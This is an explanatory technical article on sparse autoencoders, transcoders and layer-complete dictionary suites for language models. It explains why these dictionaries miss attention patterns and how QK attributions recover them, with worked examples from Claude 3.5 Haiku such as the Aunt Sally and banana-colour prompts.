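# What sparse dictionary suites covering every layer leave out of a language model's computation

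## What a layer-complete dictionary suite contains

A sparse dictionary suite is a collection of small neural networks. Each one translates the activity at one place in a large language model into a short list of directions that a person may be able to interpret. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) by passing vectors of several thousand numbers through a stack of layers. The individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for meaning in directions of the vector space, such as one for Polish surnames or one for text inside a question. A sparse dictionary is a learned list of such directions.

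Most early work on large models trained dictionaries at a single layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued that tracing a whole computation requires dictionaries throughout the model, and they published a set for every layer of two open models from Google. Other groups have since done the same for other model families. These sets are layer-complete suites, meaning that they contain at least one dictionary for each chosen site in every layer. The suites cover only a handful of sites per layer, and each layer computes many other quantities that have no dictionary.

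### The parts of a transformer layer

All the models whose suites are described below are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector, the embedding, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model that the Gemma Team (2024) described in *Gemma 2*, this vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A block computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is the token's embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Blocks affect one another only through what they write to the residual stream and read from it.

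The MLP works on each token's vector separately, while attention moves information from one position to another, a division of labour that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) take as their starting point in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, eight of them in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Every head uses four weight matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). In the standard form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head does the following at token i:

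1. It multiplies the vector at token i by W_Q to get a query, qᵢ. It multiplies the vectors at token i and at every earlier token j by W_K and W_V to get keys, kⱼ, and values, vⱼ.
2. It computes an attention score for each pair of tokens: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query.
3. It applies the softmax function to the scores, which turns them into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern.
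4. It mixes the values according to the weights: zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. It multiplies zᵢ by W_O, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues split an attention head's computation into two separable parts. The query-key (QK) circuit, formed by W_Q and W_K, determines where the head reads from. The output-value (OV) circuit, formed by W_V and W_O, determines what the head copies from there. Suppose a text contains "blackboard", split into the tokens "black" and "board", and later the token "black" again. In a head that continues repeated phrases, the QK circuit gives the earlier "board" a large weight, and the OV circuit copies it forward, making "board" a likely next token.

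Real models add details to this scheme. Gemma 2 uses rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. It also limits each raw score s by replacing it with 50 · tanh(s/50), which turns a score of 50 into about 38. Each pair of heads shares keys and values.

The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons. Gemma models use a gated version, which computes two sets of intermediate numbers and multiplies them pair by pair.

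Normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable scale. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square, RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Most transformers normalise the input of each block. Gemma 2 also normalises the output, which makes four normalisations per layer. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows that, with both normalisations, token j's contribution to the attention output at token i is divided by the RMS of the vector at j and by the RMS of the summed output of all heads at i. The second RMS depends on every token the heads attend to, so the size of one token's contribution depends on the other tokens.

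Gemma 3 replaces the previous generation's limit on attention scores with QK-norm, which applies RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on another model that uses QK-norm, gives training stability as the main reason for it, since the largest attention scores otherwise tend to grow during training.

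### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x and rewrites it, approximately, as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder produces one number for each entry in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by the corresponding number, then sums the results and a constant vector to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and there are many more of them than dimensions in x. The narrowest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 directions, about seven for each dimension of the residual stream.

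This design assumes the superposition hypothesis. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the idea that a model's vectors are sums of independent features, each with its own direction, and that only a few features are present at a time although there are more features in total than dimensions. The paper acknowledges published counterexamples and keeps the hypothesis as a working framework. Where the hypothesis fails, an SAE still returns a list of active directions, and nothing in the list shows that the vector had some other structure.

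Lieberum and colleagues therefore separate two terms that earlier papers used interchangeably. A latent is a direction that the SAE has learned, together with its activation. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. The SAE's training objective concerns features only indirectly. For Gemma Scope it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second counts the active latents. The constant λ sets the price of each additional latent. Neither term measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept, or whether the model makes any use of that direction in later layers.

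The suites enforce sparsity in different ways. Early SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, which also makes the remaining activations too small. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations and discards the rest, so every token has the same number of active latents. A JumpReLU SAE, the type in Gemma Scope, learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. He et al. combined the two methods by training with TopK and then replacing it with a threshold that leaves K latents active on average.

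### How researchers measure a dictionary

The quantities that describe most published dictionaries include width, the number of latents, and L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better at the same L0, but its extra latents do not always capture anything new. Lieberum and colleagues note that one latent in a narrow dictionary often splits into several more specialised latents in a wider one.

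The third quantity, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), measures reconstruction error. It is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than predicting the average. He et al. instead report "explained variance", which looks like 1 − FVU but divides the error by the squared length of x, so the two can differ widely. If the average vector's squared length is three times the variance around it, an SAE with an FVU of 0.20 has an explained variance of 0.95, because the error is a fifth of the variance but only a twentieth of the total squared length.

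The fourth quantity is the loss increase, or delta loss. To measure it, the researcher replaces the original activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers as usual. The model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, normally rises. FVU treats errors of the same size alike, whereas the loss increase depends on how much each error disturbs the prediction.

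In Gemma Scope, FVU is roughly the same at all sites, but the loss increase is consistently larger for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream. A single block's output is usually a small fraction of that stream, so even a large relative error in it has a limited effect on the loss. A low loss increase at an attention or MLP site is therefore weaker evidence that the dictionary is faithful than the same increase at a residual stream site.

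Some papers convert the loss increase to a percentage. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports "loss recovered", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros. Its dictionaries for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, recovered between 76% and 99% with an average of 3 to 21 active latents. The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. A loss increase of 0.1 counts as 80% recovered if zeros would raise the loss by 0.5, and as almost 99% if they would raise it by 7. Lieberum and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

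### Transcoders

An SAE on the MLP's output describes the result of a computation without describing how the MLP arrived at it. Transcoders address this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the encoder and decoder of an SAE and change the training target. The transcoder takes the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

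Here TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, z(x) is the vector of latent activations, and the last term is the sum of those activations. Each latent uses its encoder direction to detect a pattern in the MLP's input and its decoder direction to contribute to the predicted output. A trained transcoder can replace the MLP, with a sparse and much wider hidden layer instead of the original neurons.

Transcoders make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. At a single token, a latent's direct contribution to a latent in a later layer is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text, so the dot product, which is computed from the weights, describes a connection that holds for every text. With SAEs, a path through an MLP can't be split this way, because an input latent affects an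 output latent through many neurons whose responses change with the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how interpretable the latents are. They mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged each without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. The evidence on faithfulness conflicts. In GPT-2 Small, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs. But in Gemma 2 2B, transcoders trained by Lieberum and colleagues raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at equal sparsity. Their possible explanations include Gemma's gated MLPs, differences in training, and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

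A later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents don't have to account for the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that this path reduces the error at a given L0.

### Where the dictionaries read

Gemma Scope has dictionaries at three sites in each layer.

The first is the attention site. The SAE reads the vectors z from step 4 above, joined end to end across all heads, before W_O is applied. Kissane and colleagues, who introduced this arrangement, trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head so that it could capture features that several heads write together. They placed it before W_O because each latent's direction then divides into one segment per head, and the segments' lengths indicate which heads produce the latent. Since W_O is linear, they expected an SAE placed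 after it to find the same features. In Gemma, though, the output of W_O is also normalised before it enters the residual stream.

The second site is the MLP's output after normalisation, which is the vector the MLP block adds to the residual stream. The third is the residual stream after that addition. It is also the next layer's input, so one dictionary describes the end of one layer and the start of the next. The residual stream between the attention block and the MLP has no SAE. A transcoder takes a normalised copy of it as input but is not trained to reconstruct that copy.

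Four suites illustrate the range of what developers have released:

- Gemma Scope (2024), from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 at the three sites, with a few layers of the 27B version. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. It also has one set of transcoders, for the 2B model.
- Llama Scope (2024), from Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, consists of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They cover 32 layers, each with two widths of a residual-stream SAE, an attention SAE, an MLP SAE and a transcoder. He and colleagues define their attention site as the output of the attention layer.
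- Gemma Scope 2 (2025), again from Google DeepMind, uses the original three sites on five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and has transcoders for every layer. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card also lists dictionaries that span several layers. These include crosscoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at four layers together, and cross-layer transcoders, which predict the MLP outputs of the whole model and exist only for the two smallest sizes.
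- The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Some of them are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. All its dictionaries are SAEs on the residual stream, so the suite is layer-complete for a single site.

The following table traces one token through a layer of Gemma 2 2B in the order of computation. The sizes are for the 1,000th token of a text. The last column covers the ordinary single-layer dictionaries of all four suites.

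| Quantity | Numbers computed for this token | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 2,304 | Yes: the previous layer's residual-stream SAE (the first layer receives the token embedding, which has none) |
| Normalisation factors | 4, at different points in the layer; Gemma 3 has more, for queries and keys | No |
| Queries | 2,048 | No |
| Keys | 1,024 | No |
| Values | 1,024 | No |
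| Attention scores | 8,000 | No |
| Attention patterns | 8,000 | No |
| Joined head outputs, before W_O | 2,048 | Yes: attention SAE in Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 |
| Output of the attention block | 2,304 | Llama Scope only |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | 2,304 | No SAE; transcoders read a normalised copy |
| MLP neurons | 18,432 before gating | No; transcoders replace them with latents |
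| MLP output | 2,304 | Yes: MLP SAE or transcoder, except in Qwen-Scope |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | 2,304 | Yes: residual-stream SAE in all four suites |

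## Why attention patterns are missing from the dictionaries

None of the suites has a dictionary for attention scores or attention patterns. The attention SAE cannot replace one, because its input is only the mixture of values that each head produces. Different attention weights can produce the same mixture, and the same weights can have different causes.

### From the score to the head's output

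The query at token i and the key at an earlier token j are both linear functions of residual stream vectors, so in the attention score their two weight matrices combine into one, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the normalised residual stream vectors at the two tokens. In models with rotary position encoding, the combined matrix also depends on the distance between the tokens.

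This expression is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. A direction in xᵢ contributes to the score only if W_QK pairs it with some direction in xⱼ, so the score depends on the two tokens jointly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of the combined matrix cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is 256 in Gemma 2 2B. A head's queries and keys therefore each depend on at most 256 independent directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream.

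The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head uses these weights to sum the values, and Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on that sum. Their residual-stream SAEs cover the vectors that go into the score formula. The scores and weights are computed between these two points, so neither set of SAEs covers them.

### What the output does not record

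Suppose a head attends to two earlier tokens that have the same value vector, (1, 0). If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (1, 0) = (1, 0). If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the output is again (1, 0). The attention SAE receives the same input both times, so the same latents fire with the same strength and don't show which token had the larger weight. Something close to this can happen whenever a word occurs twice in a text.

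When the values differ, the output carries some information about the weights. With values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two patterns give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which an SAE could tell apart. But in a long text, a head has far more weights than output numbers. At the 1,000th token, a head in Gemma 2 2B has 1,000 weights that sum to 1, so 999 can vary freely, while its output has 256 numbers. For any given set of values, a family of patterns with at least 743 dimensions therefore gives exactly the same output.

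Researchers who want the pattern therefore take it from the model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses direct feature attribution, following Kissane and colleagues. This method multiplies each recorded attention weight aᵢⱼ by the match between token j's value and a latent's encoder direction, which gives that token's share of the latent's activation. The result shows which tokens activated the latent, but doesn't explain the attention weights.

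A head can assign the same attention weights for different reasons, so the weights alone don't reveal why the head assigned them. Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, and we omit the division by √d. In one text, the query is (1, 0) and the keys of two earlier tokens are (2, 0) and (0, 0). In another, the query is (0, 1) and the keys are (0, 2) and (0, 0). The scores are 2 and 0 in both texts, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 in both. But the first coordinate might represent a match between a title and a surname, and the second a match between two mentions of the same city. If the values are also the same, everything the head does after computing its scores is identical. Elhage and colleagues observe that once a head has computed a token's weight, the token's effect on the output no longer depends on how the head computed it.

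*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit "already legible", because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half of attention. In the example with equal values, a plot does show which of the two tokens received 0.9. But it can't show whether the match was on the title or the city, because the plot would be the same in both cases.

### Induction heads

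In some computations the choice of where to read is nearly the whole algorithm. The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe as a head that completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B]. This is the head that continues the second "black" with "board" in a text that contains "blackboard". Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs:

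1. In the first layer, a head at "board" attends to the previous token and copies information about "black" into the residual stream at "board".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "black" forms a query from "black". Its keys depend on the information that the first-layer head copied, so the query matches the token that came after "black", which is "board".
3. The induction head then copies "board" forward as a prediction.

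The link between the layers is called K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's key. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends mostly to the first token of the text and has little effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow each other are no help there, but the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also supported the account. In all the induction heads, the QK and OV circuits had mostly positive eigenvalues, which the researchers treat as an imperfect but useful sign that the QK circuit matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them.

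An induction head copies the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. In the paper's one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads also appeared to copy tokens, but they do so when the token is a plausible continuation in general. The difference is in the QK circuit. A residual-stream SAE after the first layer might well have a latent for "the previous token was black", and an attention SAE in the second layer might have one for "board" as a copied word. Neither dictionary would contain the rule that connects them, which is to find the place where the previous token equals the current one.

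### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

The same gap appears in the main method for tracing a computation through dictionaries. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its next token on a single prompt. The nodes of a graph are the latents that were active, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the dictionaries failed to reproduce. An edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

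A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the combined strength of all linear routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. Ameisen and colleagues drew such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with cross-layer transcoders in place of the MLPs.

Every route between two tokens passes through attention heads, which makes linearity difficult. Strengthening a latent at an earlier token changes the value that a head reads there. It may also change the token's key, and with it the head's weights on all the other tokens. In that case, no single number w could describe the effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the model once on the prompt, record every attention pattern and normalisation denominator, and treat them as constants. The idea comes from a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which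 one runs a model twice and reuses the first run's attention patterns in the second.

With the patterns frozen, a head's output is a fixed linear function of its input. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.9, doubling a latent's contribution to that token's value doubles its contribution to the output. The incoming edges of a latent add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold. The calculation also takes little compute. In *circuit-tracer*, one backward pass through the model gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on a target (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). An older method switched off each active latent in turn and needed a separate run for each one, while faster gradient methods gave poorer estimates.

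As a result, a graph leaves out every influence that works by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally". The obvious reason is that "Aunt" came before it. In another test, the model had to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph links the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but omits the step that picked out 1945 as correct. The researchers found by hand three latents that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they mattered.

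Such an omission can also make an important token look irrelevant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have clear paths to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns. Their interventions could confirm edges in the graph but couldn't reveal an influence through the QK circuit, because they held the attention patterns at their original values while suppressing latents.

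Frozen graphs also don't show which heads contributed to an edge. An edge is a sum over all the heads, and chains of heads, that connect two latents. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the latents. In a model with eight heads per layer, a chain can pass through any one of the heads or skip the layer, which makes about 3.5 billion possible chains across ten layers. The contributions rarely come from just one or two heads. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), accounting for 80% of the attribution in a graph took more than forty heads of an ordinary GPT-2, compared with five in a version trained further to attend sparsely.

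How much this omission matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model recalls that Michael Jordan played basketball and how it adds two-digit numbers, without explaining any attention pattern. But they say they concentrated on cases where attention was not central, and that they found many others where the omission made the graphs "essentially useless". We therefore can't tell from their successes how often the omission matters.

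Recent papers still treat attention patterns as fixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced circuits in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They describe their direct effects as exact given the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and consider this often useful in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, also treats attention weights as constants and leaves for future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

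### Do the residual-stream latents already determine the pattern?

One could object that nothing is really missing. A suite with residual-stream SAEs describes the vectors at both tokens, and the model's weights are public. Together these should fix the score. To see how far this goes, write each residual stream vector as its SAE reconstruction plus an error, x = Σₐ fₐ(x) dₐ + b + e, where fₐ is the activation of latent a, dₐ is its decoder direction, b is the decoder's constant vector and e is the error. Leaving normalisation aside, the score becomes

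√d · sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_c fₐ(xᵢ) f_c(xⱼ) · (dₐᵀ W_QK d_c) + terms with b + terms with e

The factor in brackets depends only on the weights. It measures how strongly latent a on the query side attracts a head to latent c on the key side.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed these strengths for the heads of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from existing SAEs. They flagged latents that appeared to be specialised for attention, such as those that would direct over 95% of a head's weight to ten key-side latents. They then removed flagged latents while the models were running. The median effect on the head's attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing an unflagged latent active at the same token for query-side latents, and 9 to 37 times for key-side latents. So existing dictionaries do contain latents that steer attention, and these latents can be identified from the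 weights.

The objection is right about information, since the exact residual stream vectors, their positions and the model's weights determine every score. But explaining a pattern takes more than the latents at two tokens, because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on every token's score. If two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. Adding a third token with a score of 4 lowers the first token's weight to 0.12, although its latents and score haven't changed. Liu and Deng apply a softmax across the dictionary's latents, not across the tokens of a text, each of which has many active latents.

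Friedman and colleagues found this competition in GPT-2 Small. One of their attention latents fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the latent. They call this an absence rule. When they inserted one to four copies of a distracting token, the activations of latents in the first attention layer fell further with each copy. A list of the texts that activate a latent would hardly reveal such a rule, because the rule keeps the latent from firing.

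The error terms are a separate problem, because the score multiplies two vectors and both contain errors. If the reconstructions supply 90% of what a head responds to at each token, the pairs of latents account for only 81% of the score. The exponential in the softmax can then magnify the shortfall. Two tokens with true scores of 3 get equal weight, but if the scores calculated from the latents are 2 and 3, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is low, because an SAE is trained to reduce errors in all directions equally, while a head's scores depend on a few hundred of them. Liu and Deng leave the error out of their analysis, as do Friedman and colleagues. Liu and Deng also normalise each latent separately, whereas the model normalises the whole vector.

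The number of latent pairs is another obstacle. The narrowest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents, so the table of strengths for one head has 16,384² entries, or about 268 million. The tables for all 208 heads in the model have about 56 billion. A wider dictionary reduces the error terms, but four times as many latents make sixteen times as many pairs. Fewer pairs matter on a single prompt because most latents are inactive, but with 100 active latents per token, the scores at the 1,000th token still involve about 10 million products for each head.

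These counts somewhat overstate a head's complexity. All 268 million entries derive from a matrix of rank at most 256, so singular value decomposition can write that matrix as a sum of at most 256 terms, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in certain heads of Pythia-160M, a few of these terms account for most of the relative attention between tokens when the features being looked for are present. The sum is much less sparse when those features are absent, so describing a head with a few terms works best when its task is already known.

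Friedman and colleagues tried to shorten the table directly. For each attention latent, they kept 100 key-side latents and, for each key-side latent, 100 query-side latents, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 pairs described most latents well, though latents in higher layers needed more pairs and the descriptions fitted them less closely. The test was fairly easy because it left out weaker activations, so the pairs only had to separate a latent's strongest activations from texts where it did not activate.

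A large entry in the table of query-key pairs doesn't prove that the model uses that pair. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections between transcoder latents join latents that never occur together in real text. The same can happen with query-key pairs, so finding the ones that matter takes data on which latents are active together, as well as the weights. Kamath and colleagues avoid the full table by working on one prompt at a time and ranking only the pairs that are active on that prompt.

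## Explaining attention scores with existing dictionaries

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published QK attributions, a method that ranks pairs of latents separately for each prompt. They used it to add explanations of attention to attribution graphs, which had lacked them.

### QK attributions step by step

The method takes a prompt, an attention head, two tokens i and j, and an SAE on the residual stream that enters the head's layer. The head forms its query at token i and attends to token j.

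1. Run the model on the prompt and record the residual stream at both tokens.
2. Use the SAE to split each vector into its active latents, the decoder's constant vector (the bias) and the reconstruction error.
3. Replace the normalisation before the head with a linear approximation, so that it can act on each part separately.
4. Multiply every part on the query side with every part on the key side, through the head's combined matrix W_QK.
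5. List the products in order of size, next to a description of the latents involved.

The products add up to the attention score. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 102 parts on each side and 10,404 products. Suppose a latent for titles such as "Aunt" has an activation of 2 at the query token, and a latent for the names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3 at the key token. If W_QK pairs their directions with a strength of 0.5, this pair adds 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3 to the score, before the division by √d. A pair with a negative strength lowers the score. Adding up all the products that involve one latent gives its total effect on the score.

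A large product between the query-side bias and a key-side latent means the head tends to attend to tokens where that latent is active, whatever the current token is. A large product with an error term means the score depends on something the dictionary missed.

### Head loadings and checkpointing

A large model has too many heads for anyone to read the QK attributions of each one. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge in an attribution graph. They look up QK attributions only for the heads with high loadings.

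In graphs built from transcoders, the number of possible chains of heads makes this calculation impractical. The researchers' solution is checkpointing. They place latents at every layer, so that each edge covers a single layer and no path along it goes through more than one head. They tried three ways of doing this:

- replacing the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, a kind of sparse dictionary for attention;
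- adding SAEs on the attention outputs to a graph of transcoder latents;
- using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, with no transcoders.

With the first two options, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The researchers chose the third option, which needs dictionaries at the one site that all four open suites cover.

An edge from latent s to latent t in the next layer has three parts: one that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP, and one that the residual stream carries forward directly. If s is active at token j and t at token i, the attention part is

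Σₕ fₛ fₜ · (dₜᵀ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ dₛ) · aʰᵢⱼ

Here fₛ and fₜ are the activations of the two latents, dₛ and dₜ are their decoder directions, and aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j. The factor in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the first latent's direction into the second's. Each term of the sum is one head's loading. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed factor is 0.5 for two heads, the one that gives token j a weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4, and the one that gives it a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3.

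Checkpointing explains the MLPs less well because, without transcoders, the researchers have to estimate an MLP's effect from gradients, which describe how it responds to small changes on the current prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

Even with loadings, an edge can involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that covering 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times as many heads and 16.1 times as many token pairs in ordinary GPT-2 as in a version trained further to attend sparsely.

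### Induction: "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues revisited prompts where the earlier graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku had failed. In the text about Aunt Sally, they used head loadings to find a small set of heads that connect the first "Sally" to the prediction. According to the QK attributions, these heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. At the token "Sally", they removed the latents for the name of an aunt or uncle from only the QK circuits of those heads. The OV circuits still received these latents, so the heads could have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the latents affect the prediction by directing attention.

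The researchers suspect that the test needed so many heads because, when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. An explanation of a single head's attention can therefore be right even if switching off the cause it identifies hardly changes the model's answer.

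The mechanism also needs an earlier step that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. The graph contains many edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", nearly all through the same group of heads. In these heads, query-side latents for first names interact with key-side latents for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". In a text with several titles, that interaction alone would not determine which title belongs to "Sally". Distance presumably does, but the researchers left the role of position for later work.

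A variation of the prompt shows that a head can use several matches at once. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One interaction links "Mary" on the query side to "the token after Mary" on the key side, and another links latents for the names of aunts and uncles on both sides. The cross terms between the two are weak, so no single pair of directions could account for the score. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a "dramatic oversimplification", because other interactions also contribute.

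### Multiple choice

The old graph for the question about the year the Second World War ended did not show how the model chose B over A and C. The QK attributions revealed key-side latents for a correct answer in the heads that connect option B to the answer. These latents interact with the query-side bias, so the heads always attend more to correct answers. They also interact with a query-side latent that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. This interaction makes the heads attend even more to correct answers when the model has to choose an option.

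Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" latents on option B's tokens. In further tests, they also added these latents to the tokens of option A or C. The interventions changed the model's answer and supported the proposed mechanism.

The explanation covers how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it decides which option to mark. The "correct answer" latents seem to draw on latents for 1945 as the end of the war and latents for "end of World War 2" in the question. This is where the model uses its historical knowledge, but the researchers could not trace the step further because error nodes, which represent the dictionary's reconstruction error, hid the inputs from other tokens.

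### Checking a statement: "the color of a banana is yellow?"

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to recall the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In the graph for the yellow version, the answer "Yes" traces back to a latent for plausible properties of things. In the red version, "No" traces back to a latent for discordant statements. Both latents receive strong inputs from the token "banana", mainly from latents for bananas and for nouns in general. These inputs differ somewhat between the versions, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers.

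The edges are carried by two groups of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads and discordance heads. An interaction between yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. An interaction between red and banana does the opposite. The comparison therefore happens inside the QK circuits, and the answer depends on which group attends to "banana". A graph that sums over all heads and freezes their attention patterns would not show this comparison.

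To test this account, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt, strengthening a latent for red and suppressing one for yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads was also enough to change the answer. But the researchers had to scale the concordance heads more to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". One possible reason is that "Yes" requires a match from several concordance heads, each checking a different aspect of the statement, while a mismatch from a single discordance head is enough for "No".

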